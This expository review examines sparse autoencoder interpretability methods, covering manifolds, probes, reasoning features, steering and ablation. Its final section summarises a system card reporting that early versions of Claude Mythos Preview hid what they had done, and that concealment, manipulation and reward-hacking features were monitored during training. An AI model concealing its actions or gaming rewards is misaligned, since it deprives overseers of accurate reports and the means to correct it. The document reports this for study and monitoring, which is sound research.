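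Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied which of these happens in practice. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a model arranges the values of a concept. In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features rebuilds all of it, and tiles it if different features cover different parts. They examined days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE.

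The SAEs needed many more features to rebuild a manifold than it had dimensions, and those features overlapped. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some features that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone looking for a feature for 1987 might find only a "years ending in 7" feature and a "1980s" feature, which together identify the year.

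The curves also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from the average position of one value to that of another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This supports the claim that the model uses the position on the curve, even though there may be no single feature for that position. The team cautions that the term "manifold" is partly a convention, and that no one yet knows whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

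Searching for groups of features can recover some of what a search for single features misses. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how strongly one feature's activity promoted or suppressed another's. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that appeared to track uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by the similarity of their decoder directions worked much less well. The researchers call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

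### Comparison with supervised probes

If a concept has labelled examples, a researcher can train a probe directly on the model's activations, without an SAE. SAE features might still help when examples are few or unreliable, because a small set of meaningful features offers fewer ways to fit noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

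For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner who picks the most accurate method on validation data would do better on new data if SAE probes were among the options. This avoids making SAEs look better than they are, as testing many and reporting the best one would have done. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy on new data would have been slightly lower than without SAE probes.

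SAE probes also showed no average benefit in the harder conditions, where they were expected to help. The team reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. They also tested eight tasks on text that differed from the training data, for instance in its language. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on these tasks.

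One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed text by 0.024, so irrelevant features were part of the problem in this case.

These results cover two families of published SAEs on two models, and better SAEs might do better. But the results make a probe a more sensible first test than a feature search when someone suspects that a model does not encode a concept. A probe learns from examples of the concept itself, and it can use the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the probe succeeds where the feature search failed, the activations contain the information, although the model may not use it and a random network might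 contain it too. If the probe also fails, the case for absence is stronger, but only for that layer and for the patterns that kind of probe can detect.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, accept that SAEs do poorly at detecting concepts the researcher specifies in advance. Many other methods can look for those concepts. They argue that researchers should instead use SAEs for discovery, when they don't know which concepts matter and want a list of candidates. Probes can't supply that list, because somebody has to choose a concept before training a probe for it.

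In one of their main examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines and selected features that predicted how much engagement each headline received. The researchers then used the labels of those features as hypotheses about what attracts readers. Another example is research on which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem.

Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs underperform at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. Such losses matter less for discovery. A feature for "starts with S" can alert a researcher to the importance of first letters even if it is inactive on "short". In the headline example, it also hardly matters that the SAE misses some of the language model's own variables, because the hypotheses are about headlines and researchers can test them on new ones.

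The proposal therefore answers much of the criticism based on probes, but it separates the two kinds of task too cleanly. Finding a misleading pattern in a dataset is a discovery task, since nobody knows the pattern beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using SAEs to find such patterns and to spot poor-quality data. The results looked promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Researchers therefore need to compare discovery methods with strong alternatives too.

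Using an SAE to discover concepts also can't show that a concept is absent. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE to list the concepts that influence a model's medical advice, and the patient's income is not on the list. Income may still influence the advice through a rare concept that has no feature, or through a group of features, none of which is labeled as related to income.

Once a researcher has used a feature to identify a concept, they can switch to a probe to detect it. But if they take the probe's positive training examples from texts that activate the feature, the probe may learn to ignore the cases the feature misses, such as promises in wedding vows.

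## Reasoning features and the words that go with reasoning

A feature search can miss a concept that the model represents. It can also appear to find a concept when it has only found a feature for something that usually accompanies it. This second error is a particular risk with reasoning, because phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "first, I need to" are far more common when language models work through problems in writing than on ordinary web pages.

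Many searches for reasoning features use contrastive selection. Researchers run two collections of text through a model, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and select the features that are much more active on the first. A common measure of the difference is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}.$$

A text's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its tokens. The average score is $\bar{a}_R$ for the reasoning texts and $\bar{a}_N$ for the others, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

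A feature that only detects the word "wait" can score very well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its activation is 10 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and that the word appears in 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others. The averages are then 4 and 0.2, the standard deviation is about 3.6, and $d$ is about 1.05. The score would be the same even if none of the texts contained any reconsideration.

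### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features chosen this way represent reasoning. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not activate on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic. Contrastive selection tests only the first criterion.

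The team took reasoning texts from a collection of hard mathematics problems and a collection of general questions, both with written-out solutions. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They cut every passage to 64 tokens and selected up to 100 features in each of 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning collection or ranking measure. In the 14 main configurations, the average $d$ of the selected features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the invented "wait" detector would have scored above average in all of them.

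For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, and kept whichever raised the feature's activation most. They then calculated a new value of $d$ for each feature by comparing 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. The following totals are summed over the main configurations, so a feature is counted once for each configuration that selected it.

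| Effect of the inserted words | Value of $d$ | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The paper's summary describes 45 to 90% of candidates as "activating" after the insertion, depending on the configuration. That range includes small effects, and it falls to 29 to 75% when only medium and large ones are counted. Keeping the best of eight methods could exaggerate the effects, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2.

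The results also differ between models. In the two older Gemma 2 models, 43 to 56% of candidates responded to the inserted words, but the effect was large for only 1 to 8%. In the main configuration with the most resistant features, the average activation rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 after the insertion, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The medians were further apart, at 26, 69 and 144. A few words can therefore account for much of what many of these features respond to, but not always for all of it.

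### Counterexamples written by a language model

The candidates that did not respond to inserted words might still have been reasoning features. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. They had the language model Gemini 3 Pro read the texts that activated each feature most and propose what the feature detects. The model then wrote ordinary texts that fitted this hypothesis but were meant to contain no reasoning, and paraphrased the activating texts in ways that were meant to keep the reasoning.

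An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its highest level on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that level. Gemini made five attempts at each kind of text per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It then classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features examined in the other eight configurations.

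Some of these verdicts are easy to accept. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on the phrase "First, I need to" in a solution that divides nine cookies among three friends. It was just as active when the phrase introduced wiping a table, and it was inactive on a paraphrase of the solution that left the phrase out.

Others are less convincing. The paper prints the texts for 20 features, and some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts contain reasoning. In one, the narrator sets out to find which car tyre is low by looking up the recommended pressure. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning in the original. One turns a passage that plans an answer about the ethics of AI into a plain statement that the risks are greatest during data collection. A planning feature that was active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase would be working correctly.

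The procedure is also strict, since fifty attempts of each kind could turn up three failures even in a fairly good detector. But for most of these features, failures were not rare. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 115 needed at most two, which means at least three failures within ten attempts of each kind.

A positive control would have helped to interpret the result. Ma and colleagues do not report running the procedure on a feature that already had good evidence behind it, such as one for a landmark. If that feature had survived, the failure of all 248 would be stronger evidence. If it had also failed within two rounds, the test would be too severe to show anything specific about reasoning.

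### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They divide the activation vector for a reasoning text into two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The first part is a stable cue, such as "wait", with direction $v_1$ and strength $a$. The second part, $g$, covers everything that varies between equivalent pieces of reasoning, including phrasing and how the argument divides into steps. The model treats this variation as random and spreads it evenly over $n$ other directions, with $b$ setting its overall size.

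The dictionary in the theorem is ideal, with one feature for the cue and one for each of the other directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it would rebuild $h$ exactly. A penalty of $\lambda$ moves every activation towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero. The theorem concerns the share of the varying part's energy (its squared length) that the features recover. On average this share is at most

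$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

With $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $n = 400$, the strength in each direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, but it must exceed 0.1 to register. Only about 18 of the 400 directions exceed this threshold on a typical text, and the strength in each is then reduced by 0.1. Here $u = 2$, so the features recover at most about 5% of the energy. The exact formula in the proof gives about 1%. A cue of strength 1 is reduced only to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its energy.

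The result depends on how many directions share the variation. With 16 directions instead of 400, each has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the features recover about half of the energy. The varying part disappears because it is spread thinly across many directions, not because features compete with each other, as they do in absorption.

A second theorem, which covers TopK SAEs, is weaker at realistic settings. With 400 directions and 32 active features, its upper limit on the recovered share is above 100%, so it rules out no possible value.

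The argument is weakest in its description of $g$, which assumes that different pieces of reasoning have no direction in common apart from the cue. If a language model had a variable for "abandoning an approach", with the same direction whatever the wording, that direction would be just as stable as the one for "wait", and the same calculation shows that it would survive the penalty. The theorem explains why an SAE would keep a cue and lose variation that has no common direction, but it can't show that reasoning has no common direction once the cue is removed. Ma and colleagues themselves present their theoretical model as simplified and its value as motivational.

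### What the failures leave open

All these tests concern single features. Ma and colleagues do not rule out features that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread across many features. Their result is evidence against calling any of the selected features "the reasoning feature", but the model's activations may still carry information about reasoning.

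The passages were also only 64 tokens long, or about 50 words, which leaves little room to try an approach, find the mistake and start again. Selection would therefore have been more likely to pick out a feature for an opening phrase than one for that whole pattern.

The term "reasoning feature" is also ambiguous because the models in these experiments mostly read reasoning that other models had produced. The mathematics solutions, for example, came from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. A feature that is active while Gemma reads another model's solution may have nothing to do with how Gemma solves a problem.

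The steering study comes closer to that question, but it is small. The team added the directions of three top-ranked features to Gemma 3 12B, each at twice its maximum activation. On 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy went from 27% without steering to 20%, 10% and 27% with the three features respectively. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it went from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is wrong for two of the three features. A score of 14% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steering disrupted the model's answers in general. The study did not test random directions of the same strength, so it offers little evidence for or against a link with reasoning.

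Words like "wait" can also affect the reasoning that follows, because a model that writes out its reasoning takes its own earlier words as input. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, to examine features active just before "wait". In the one family of models studied, some of these features both predicted the word and influenced how the model went on to reason, which shows that a feature tied to a word can also have a role in reasoning.

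But the same word can accompany different activities. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer as a model worked and found that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump in that probability. Before the jump, the model tends to use the word when extending or reconsidering its reasoning. After the jump, it has usually reached its solution and is checking or summarising it. A detector of "wait" would not distinguish between these uses.

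### Backtracking without the usual words

Suppose we want to know whether a feature detects backtracking, which means revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information, or only the word "wait". A text can contain both backtracking and the word, only backtracking, only the word, or neither.

| | A choice is revised | No choice is revised |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" is present | "Wait, 91 is 7 times 13, so it isn't prime." | "Passengers wait on platform two." |
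| "Wait" is absent | "The bridge was shut, so they drove back and took the ferry." | "The museum opens at nine." |

Ordinary collections contain mostly the top-left and bottom-right kinds, on which the two detectors agree. The other two kinds separate them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, ran this test on several kinds of SAE, all trained on activations from one layer of the language model Qwen3.5-9B-Base over the same billion tokens. Two were token-level SAEs, which encode each token's activation vector separately, like the SAEs described so far. The others were chunk-level SAEs, which encode the average activation vector of a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk SAEs reconstruct that average, Cross-Chunk SAEs use it to predict the average of a neighbouring span, and Joint-Chunk SAEs do both.

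Averaging over a span weakens a cue that appears at only one token. If "wait" adds 10 to a direction at one token of a 128-token span, it adds only about 0.08 to the average, whereas anything present throughout the span keeps its full strength. In random samples of 1,000 features, a language model judging blind rated 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features as reflecting a general concept rather than just a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% of features from BatchTopK, one of the token-level SAEs.

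For the reasoning test, Wang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages for each of five relations: backtracking, planning, causal mechanism, conditional assumption and induction. They used 400 of each relation's passages to choose one feature for that relation from each SAE, and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of a sample of documents from the Pile. The model then rewrote every test passage twice, once keeping the relation but removing the cue words, and once keeping cue words but removing the relation.

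The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the 100 cue-free passages. The corresponding features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%, which is no higher than the false-positive rate their thresholds allowed on unrelated documents. With 100 passages, this difference is too large to be due to chance. The token-level results confirm the pattern Ma and colleagues found in other models.

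The comparison between the two kinds of SAE is less even than it looks from the figures. The team chose which words to remove using a list of familiar cues and words that had activated the token-level features, but did not draw on words that had activated the chunk-level features. The cue-free passages therefore lacked the words that the token-level features relied on most, but could still contain words that the Mean-Chunk feature relied on. The words kept in the cue-only versions also came from the token-level features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is anchored to the baselines, and defend it as a realistic picture of searches in which the usual words are missing. This supports the test's practical relevance, but does not settle whether the Mean-Chunk feature follows backtracking or a different set of cues.

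The same language model wrote both the texts used to choose the features and the texts used to test them. Its stories about changed plans might have a typical shape or tone that people's stories lack. Only one backtracking feature came from each SAE, so the 66% figure is for a single feature in one model.

Some of the other results are weaker. On the original passages, with their cues intact, Temporal, a token-level SAE, had the best average recall. The study also combines the two controls into a generalisation score, which is the average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. Across the five relations, three further versions of Joint-Chunk scored 59 to 64%, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal scored 25.9%. A detector that never responds would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage but correctly ignore every cue-only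 one. The Joint-Chunk scores are only 9 to 14 points above that baseline.

Temporal's score of 25.9% is low enough to show that its features were responding to the cue words. Even if they had missed every cue-free passage, they must have responded to at least 48% of the cue-only ones to score that low.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. A token-level feature can flag a document because of a single token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged BatchTopK's feature activations over 128-token spans and reset the thresholds, its recall of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points, and the share of cue-only passages it correctly left unflagged rose by 24 points.

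The study makes it plausible that averaged activations carry information about changes of plan that individual token-level features do not isolate. If so, those features fail partly because of the SAEs, and their failure is poor evidence about what the model represents. But detecting backtracking by people, as in a passage about travellers who turn back at a closed bridge, does not show that the feature plays any part in the model's own backtracking.

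### Separating a concept from its companions

Some definitions of a behaviour make it impossible to tell whether a feature detects reasoning or only the words that go with it. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts an attempt at a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm". By this rule, 1,584 of 4,550 attempts backtracked. The rule cannot reveal that a feature merely detects "wait", because every attempt containing the word counts as backtracking.

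A definition based on what the model does avoids this problem. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal states without writing the steps down. It counted a case as backtracking when a model favoured one answer for at least three steps, later favoured another for at least three, and ended with the second. This happened in 32% of cases, without the model writing "wait". In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the switches were not random.

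Researchers could apply a similar definition to models that write out their reasoning. They would need some solutions in which the model's favoured answer changes without any of the usual words, such as "wait", and others in which "wait" appears after the answer has settled. A feature that is active on the first group and inactive on the second would track the revision rather than the word. It might still track something else that accompanies backtracking, such as a drop in confidence. To test for that, researchers would need solutions in which confidence drops but the answer stays the same.

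## Turning features up and removing them

A feature that is active whenever a model revises its own plans may play no part in the revision, because both could depend on something else, such as the difficulty of the problem. Steering (turning the feature up) and ablation (removing it) can rule this out. What else these experiments show depends on how researchers change the feature, and by how much.

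### The bridge feature at ten times its maximum

Templeton and colleagues set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, the model would normally answer that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reported that with the feature turned up, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". The company then put the steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user with $10 to spend it on the bridge toll, and would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

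The feature's label, which came from the texts that activated it most, correctly predicted what steering would produce. The feature was inactive on such prompts before the team turned it up, so adding its direction caused the talk about the bridge. Anthropic went further and inferred that such features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses its representations.

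Steering at ten times the maximum isn't enough to support that inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that later layers use a variable for the bridge with direction $u$, and the model mentions the bridge when the activation vector reaches 1 along $u$. The feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.2 with $u$, and its highest natural activation is 2. At that level, it adds $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ along $u$, which is too little to trigger a mention. At ten times that level, it adds 4, and the model mentions the bridge. The feature passes the steering test, although it alone never triggers a mention of the bridge on real text.

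Negative settings also lie outside anything that happens on real text, because a feature's activation is never below zero. Templeton and colleagues, for example, set their feature for faulty code to minus five times its maximum, and the model predicted the output of a faulty program as if the bug weren't there.

The evidence for the team's addition feature is stronger. The feature is active on functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function, but not on functions that multiply. On a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the team set the feature to five times its maximum, and the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This result alone would be the same kind of evidence as the model's talk about the bridge. But the team also estimated how much each feature contributed at its ordinary strength. When the model had to run code with an addition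 function, the addition feature was among the ten largest contributors.

### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) examined whether steering works as predictably on standard tests as in selected examples. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Two sets of questions, MMLU and PubMedQA, measured the model's general knowledge. A third, BBQ, measured nine kinds of social bias, and a fourth covered opinions on abortion and immigration.

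For all 29 features, the model's general knowledge held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of a feature's maximum, as in the earlier study, the setting that made the model talk about the bridge was twice the upper limit.

Steering had unexpected effects even within the usable range. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, although someone reading the label might expect it to fall. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age bias. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. But the features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories.

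Side effects can occur even when an SAE has separated its features well, because the model itself may associate views on abortion with views on immigration. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that changing the prompt was about as targeted as steering, which fits this explanation. The results were also noisy, because the team estimated the model's answer to each question from only ten samples.

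Later comparisons of steering methods had mixed results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Wu and colleagues (2025) found SAE features unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler methods. Arad and colleagues (2025) found that success depends on the type of feature, because some features mainly capture patterns in the input while others have an understandable effect on the output. A poor steering result may therefore mean that researchers chose the wrong features.

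### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature might be active on an opening bracket and make a closing bracket more likely later. Someone who reads the texts that activate it most would label it "opening brackets", and someone who steers with it would label it "closing brackets". Both labels are right, but the first describes the feature's input role and the second describes its output role.

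Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for both roles in the weights of the SAE and the language model, without running any text. They compared a feature's encoder vector $w_i$ with each token's embedding $e_t$, and its decoder direction $d_i$ with the vector $u_t$ that the model uses to score token $t$ as the next token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two measures are

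$$\text{input}_i(t) = w_i \cdot e_t, \qquad \text{output}_i(t) = d_i \cdot u_t.$$

A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely. Liu and Deng then counted the features whose scores concentrated on a group of similar tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers passed this test for input scores, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. Almost no features in the first layers passed it for output scores, but more than half did in the last layers. A good label for an early feature may therefore be of little use for predicting which words the feature promotes.

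Other features affect attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which features would affect attention in the next layer, and then ablated them. The median effect on attention was at least 43 times that of a matched feature for features that determine which tokens a token attends to, and at least 9 times for features that determine how much attention a token receives. They tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, so the effects may be smaller on ordinary text. Still, the results show that a feature can matter to the computation without promoting any recognisable word.

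A feature's output role can also change with the context. Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying. A copying feature should promote "apple" when the text calls for "apple", and "car" when it calls for "car". To measure such variation, they removed a feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens as a vector $\Delta_c$ for each context $c$. One of their measures is the average cosine between these vectors over $n$ contexts:

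$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'}).$$

If removing the feature always has the same effect, $C$ is 1. If removing it lowers only the score for "apple" in one context and only the score for "car" in another, $C$ is 0.

In three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of 10,632 value-like features with enough data had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Most features in both groups had no pattern that the method could classify, so we can't conclude that their effects are random. But the result is evidence against assuming that turning up a typical feature always strengthens, or always weakens, the same behaviour. The bridge feature did seem to work this way, but it was turned up to a strength that could have hidden differences between contexts.

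### Removing features at their ordinary strength

Ablation avoids the problem of excessive strength because it removes only what a feature contributes to a given text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

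Several of these features were only weakly active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation on this prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect, so a list of the strongest activations would have been a poor guide to which features the model was using.

The researchers also asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, expecting the answer Boston. Removing the Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects, but removing the California and Los Angeles features had little, as we would expect if the model uses them to find the state. General damage from removing any feature would not produce this difference. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and some other comparison cities brought up features for trivia questions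 or geography instead.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran ablations on a much larger scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied single-token features, which respond to a single word and its variants, and measured how removing a feature changed the model's score, or logit, for that word. As a control, they removed random features of similar strength from the same SAE. They tested 208 layers, counting a layer once for each SAE trained on it. In 178 of them, removing single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing the random features did.

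Here, a feature is "necessary" if removing it lowers the score, though the model may still succeed without it. The table converts the average changes into odds, assuming all other words' scores stay the same.

| Type of word | Average change in logit | Odds of predicting the word, compared with before | Features with a change above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 59% | 58% |
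| Function words | −0.220 | 80% | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 93% | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 94% | 13% |

Content nouns account for about half of the features, and their average effect is small. However, this measure could miss a more important use. A model may use information about the word "bridge" to predict "toll", but the study measured only the score for "bridge".

The effects also depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features from the last quarter of the layers changed the final score 13 to 30 times as much as removing features from the first quarter. Early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed as late ones did, though part of this difference may be because more layers follow an early one.

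The results also depended on the type of SAE. On Gemma 3 1B, features from BatchTopK SAEs had significant effects in 18 of 25 layers, compared with 9 of 26 for features from Google DeepMind's GemmaScope SAEs. A researcher could therefore reach different conclusions about the same layer depending on which SAE they used.

Cho and colleagues found their largest contrast with a third family, LlamaScope. After removing one of its features, they tried to read the word from the remaining activation vector. The word's rank number among possible words at most doubled in 96 to 98% of cases, compared with 62 to 71% for GemmaScope on the Gemma 2 models. This suggests that other features carried much of the same information. The abstract describes the contrast as one between SAEs on the same base model, but the full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the other SAEs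 only on Gemma models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the SAEs and how much from the language models.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

Suppose a model completing the sentence "Paris, the city of the Eiffel Tower, is in" can get "France" from the city's name or from the tower. Suppose also that each source adds 3 to the support for "France", and that the model gives that answer whenever the support is at least 2.

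| Pathway removed | Support for "France" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | France |
| City name | 3 | France |
| Tower | 3 | France |
| Both | 0 | Something else |

If a model uses two pathways to produce an answer and either would be enough alone, removing just one will not change the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not refute the claim that the model uses the removed feature.

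A backup pathway can also produce this null result. Suppose the model normally uses only the city's name, and uses the tower only if the name doesn't produce an answer. Removing the name pathway leaves the answer unchanged, even though it was the only pathway in use before the removal.

Recording the support as well as the answer helps in the first case, because the support falls from 6 to 3. But it won't help if a later layer's output depends only on whether the support is at least 2, since nothing after that layer would change.

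An SAE can itself add redundancy by dividing one model variable among several features, so that removing one leaves the others in place. Information can also remain in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which most ablations leave untouched. The LlamaScope result probably reflects this kind of redundancy, because Cho and colleagues tested for the word at the same layer, before any later layer could have made up for the loss.

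Removing features in groups can reveal effects that are missed when redundant features are removed one at a time. For each of four tasks, including copying and translation, Hoang and colleagues removed all the features active on at least 90% of the task's examples. In one task, the model had to give the label the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine features from a TopK SAE reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples it had previously answered correctly. Removing nine random features of similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

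Removing the selected groups did more damage than the average control in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest gap was only 2.6 percentage points (95.7% versus 98.3%). This is good evidence that the model uses the information these groups carry, particularly where the drop was large. It does not show that the model relies on every feature in a group.

### What would support a use claim

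Researchers could test whether Claude 3 Sonnet uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature to answer questions about that bridge. They could ask which city the Brooklyn Bridge is in, and replace the Brooklyn Bridge features with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, set to a level it reaches on real text about the Golden Gate Bridge. If the answer changed from New York to San Francisco, this would show that the feature has the expected effect at normal strength, which the original steering test could not show.

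Researchers would also need to remove the feature while the model answers questions that describe the bridge without naming it. If the model then answered fewer correctly, that would show its ordinary answers depend on the feature. If nothing changed, they would next remove other features that might act as backups. Templeton and colleagues' list of the features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" includes some candidates. Besides the bridge feature, it has features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and for landmarks.

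Removing five features could make the model's answers worse in general, so the researchers should check that it still answers questions about other bridges and San Francisco's weather. They should also repeat both experiments with random directions of the same length and with other equally active features. If those produced similar changes, the results would be due to the size of the disturbance and not to anything particular to the bridge feature.

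If removing the whole group still changed nothing, a probe trained on the remaining activations could help explain why. If the probe could still identify the bridge, the ablation left that information in place, so the null result would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. If the probe couldn't, and the model still answered correctly, the model probably doesn't need that information at that layer to answer these questions.

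## Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

The experiments so far mostly start from a feature and test what it does. Investigators can also start from a record of a model misbehaving and use the features active at the time to infer what the model was doing. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while early versions hid what they had done. Anthropic saw such cover-ups only in a few rare cases, and not in the final version.

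### Three instruments

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers then used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for a preset list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a task's reward through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose). They later added features they noticed in individual transcripts. The card illustrates the features with the texts that activate them most and the words they make more likely. The evidence for a label such as "strategic manipulation" is therefore the same kind that first suggested the label "Golden Gate Bridge". It doesn't include the checks on weak activations and other languages that made the bridge label convincing.

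The company also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to write a description of the activation vector at one token. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain made-up details. But if a concept keeps recurring in them, especially across several tokens, Anthropic treats this as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept.

Emotion vectors, the remaining instrument, are not SAE features. Researchers make one by averaging the model's activations over stories in which a character feels a given emotion, then comparing the result with the average for other stories. As with a probe, they have to choose the concept beforehand. Anthropic made "persona vectors" for traits such as caution in a similar way.

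During training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. It then used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. Discarding them was sensible, and it shows that Anthropic did not assume these features are active only when the model itself misbehaves.

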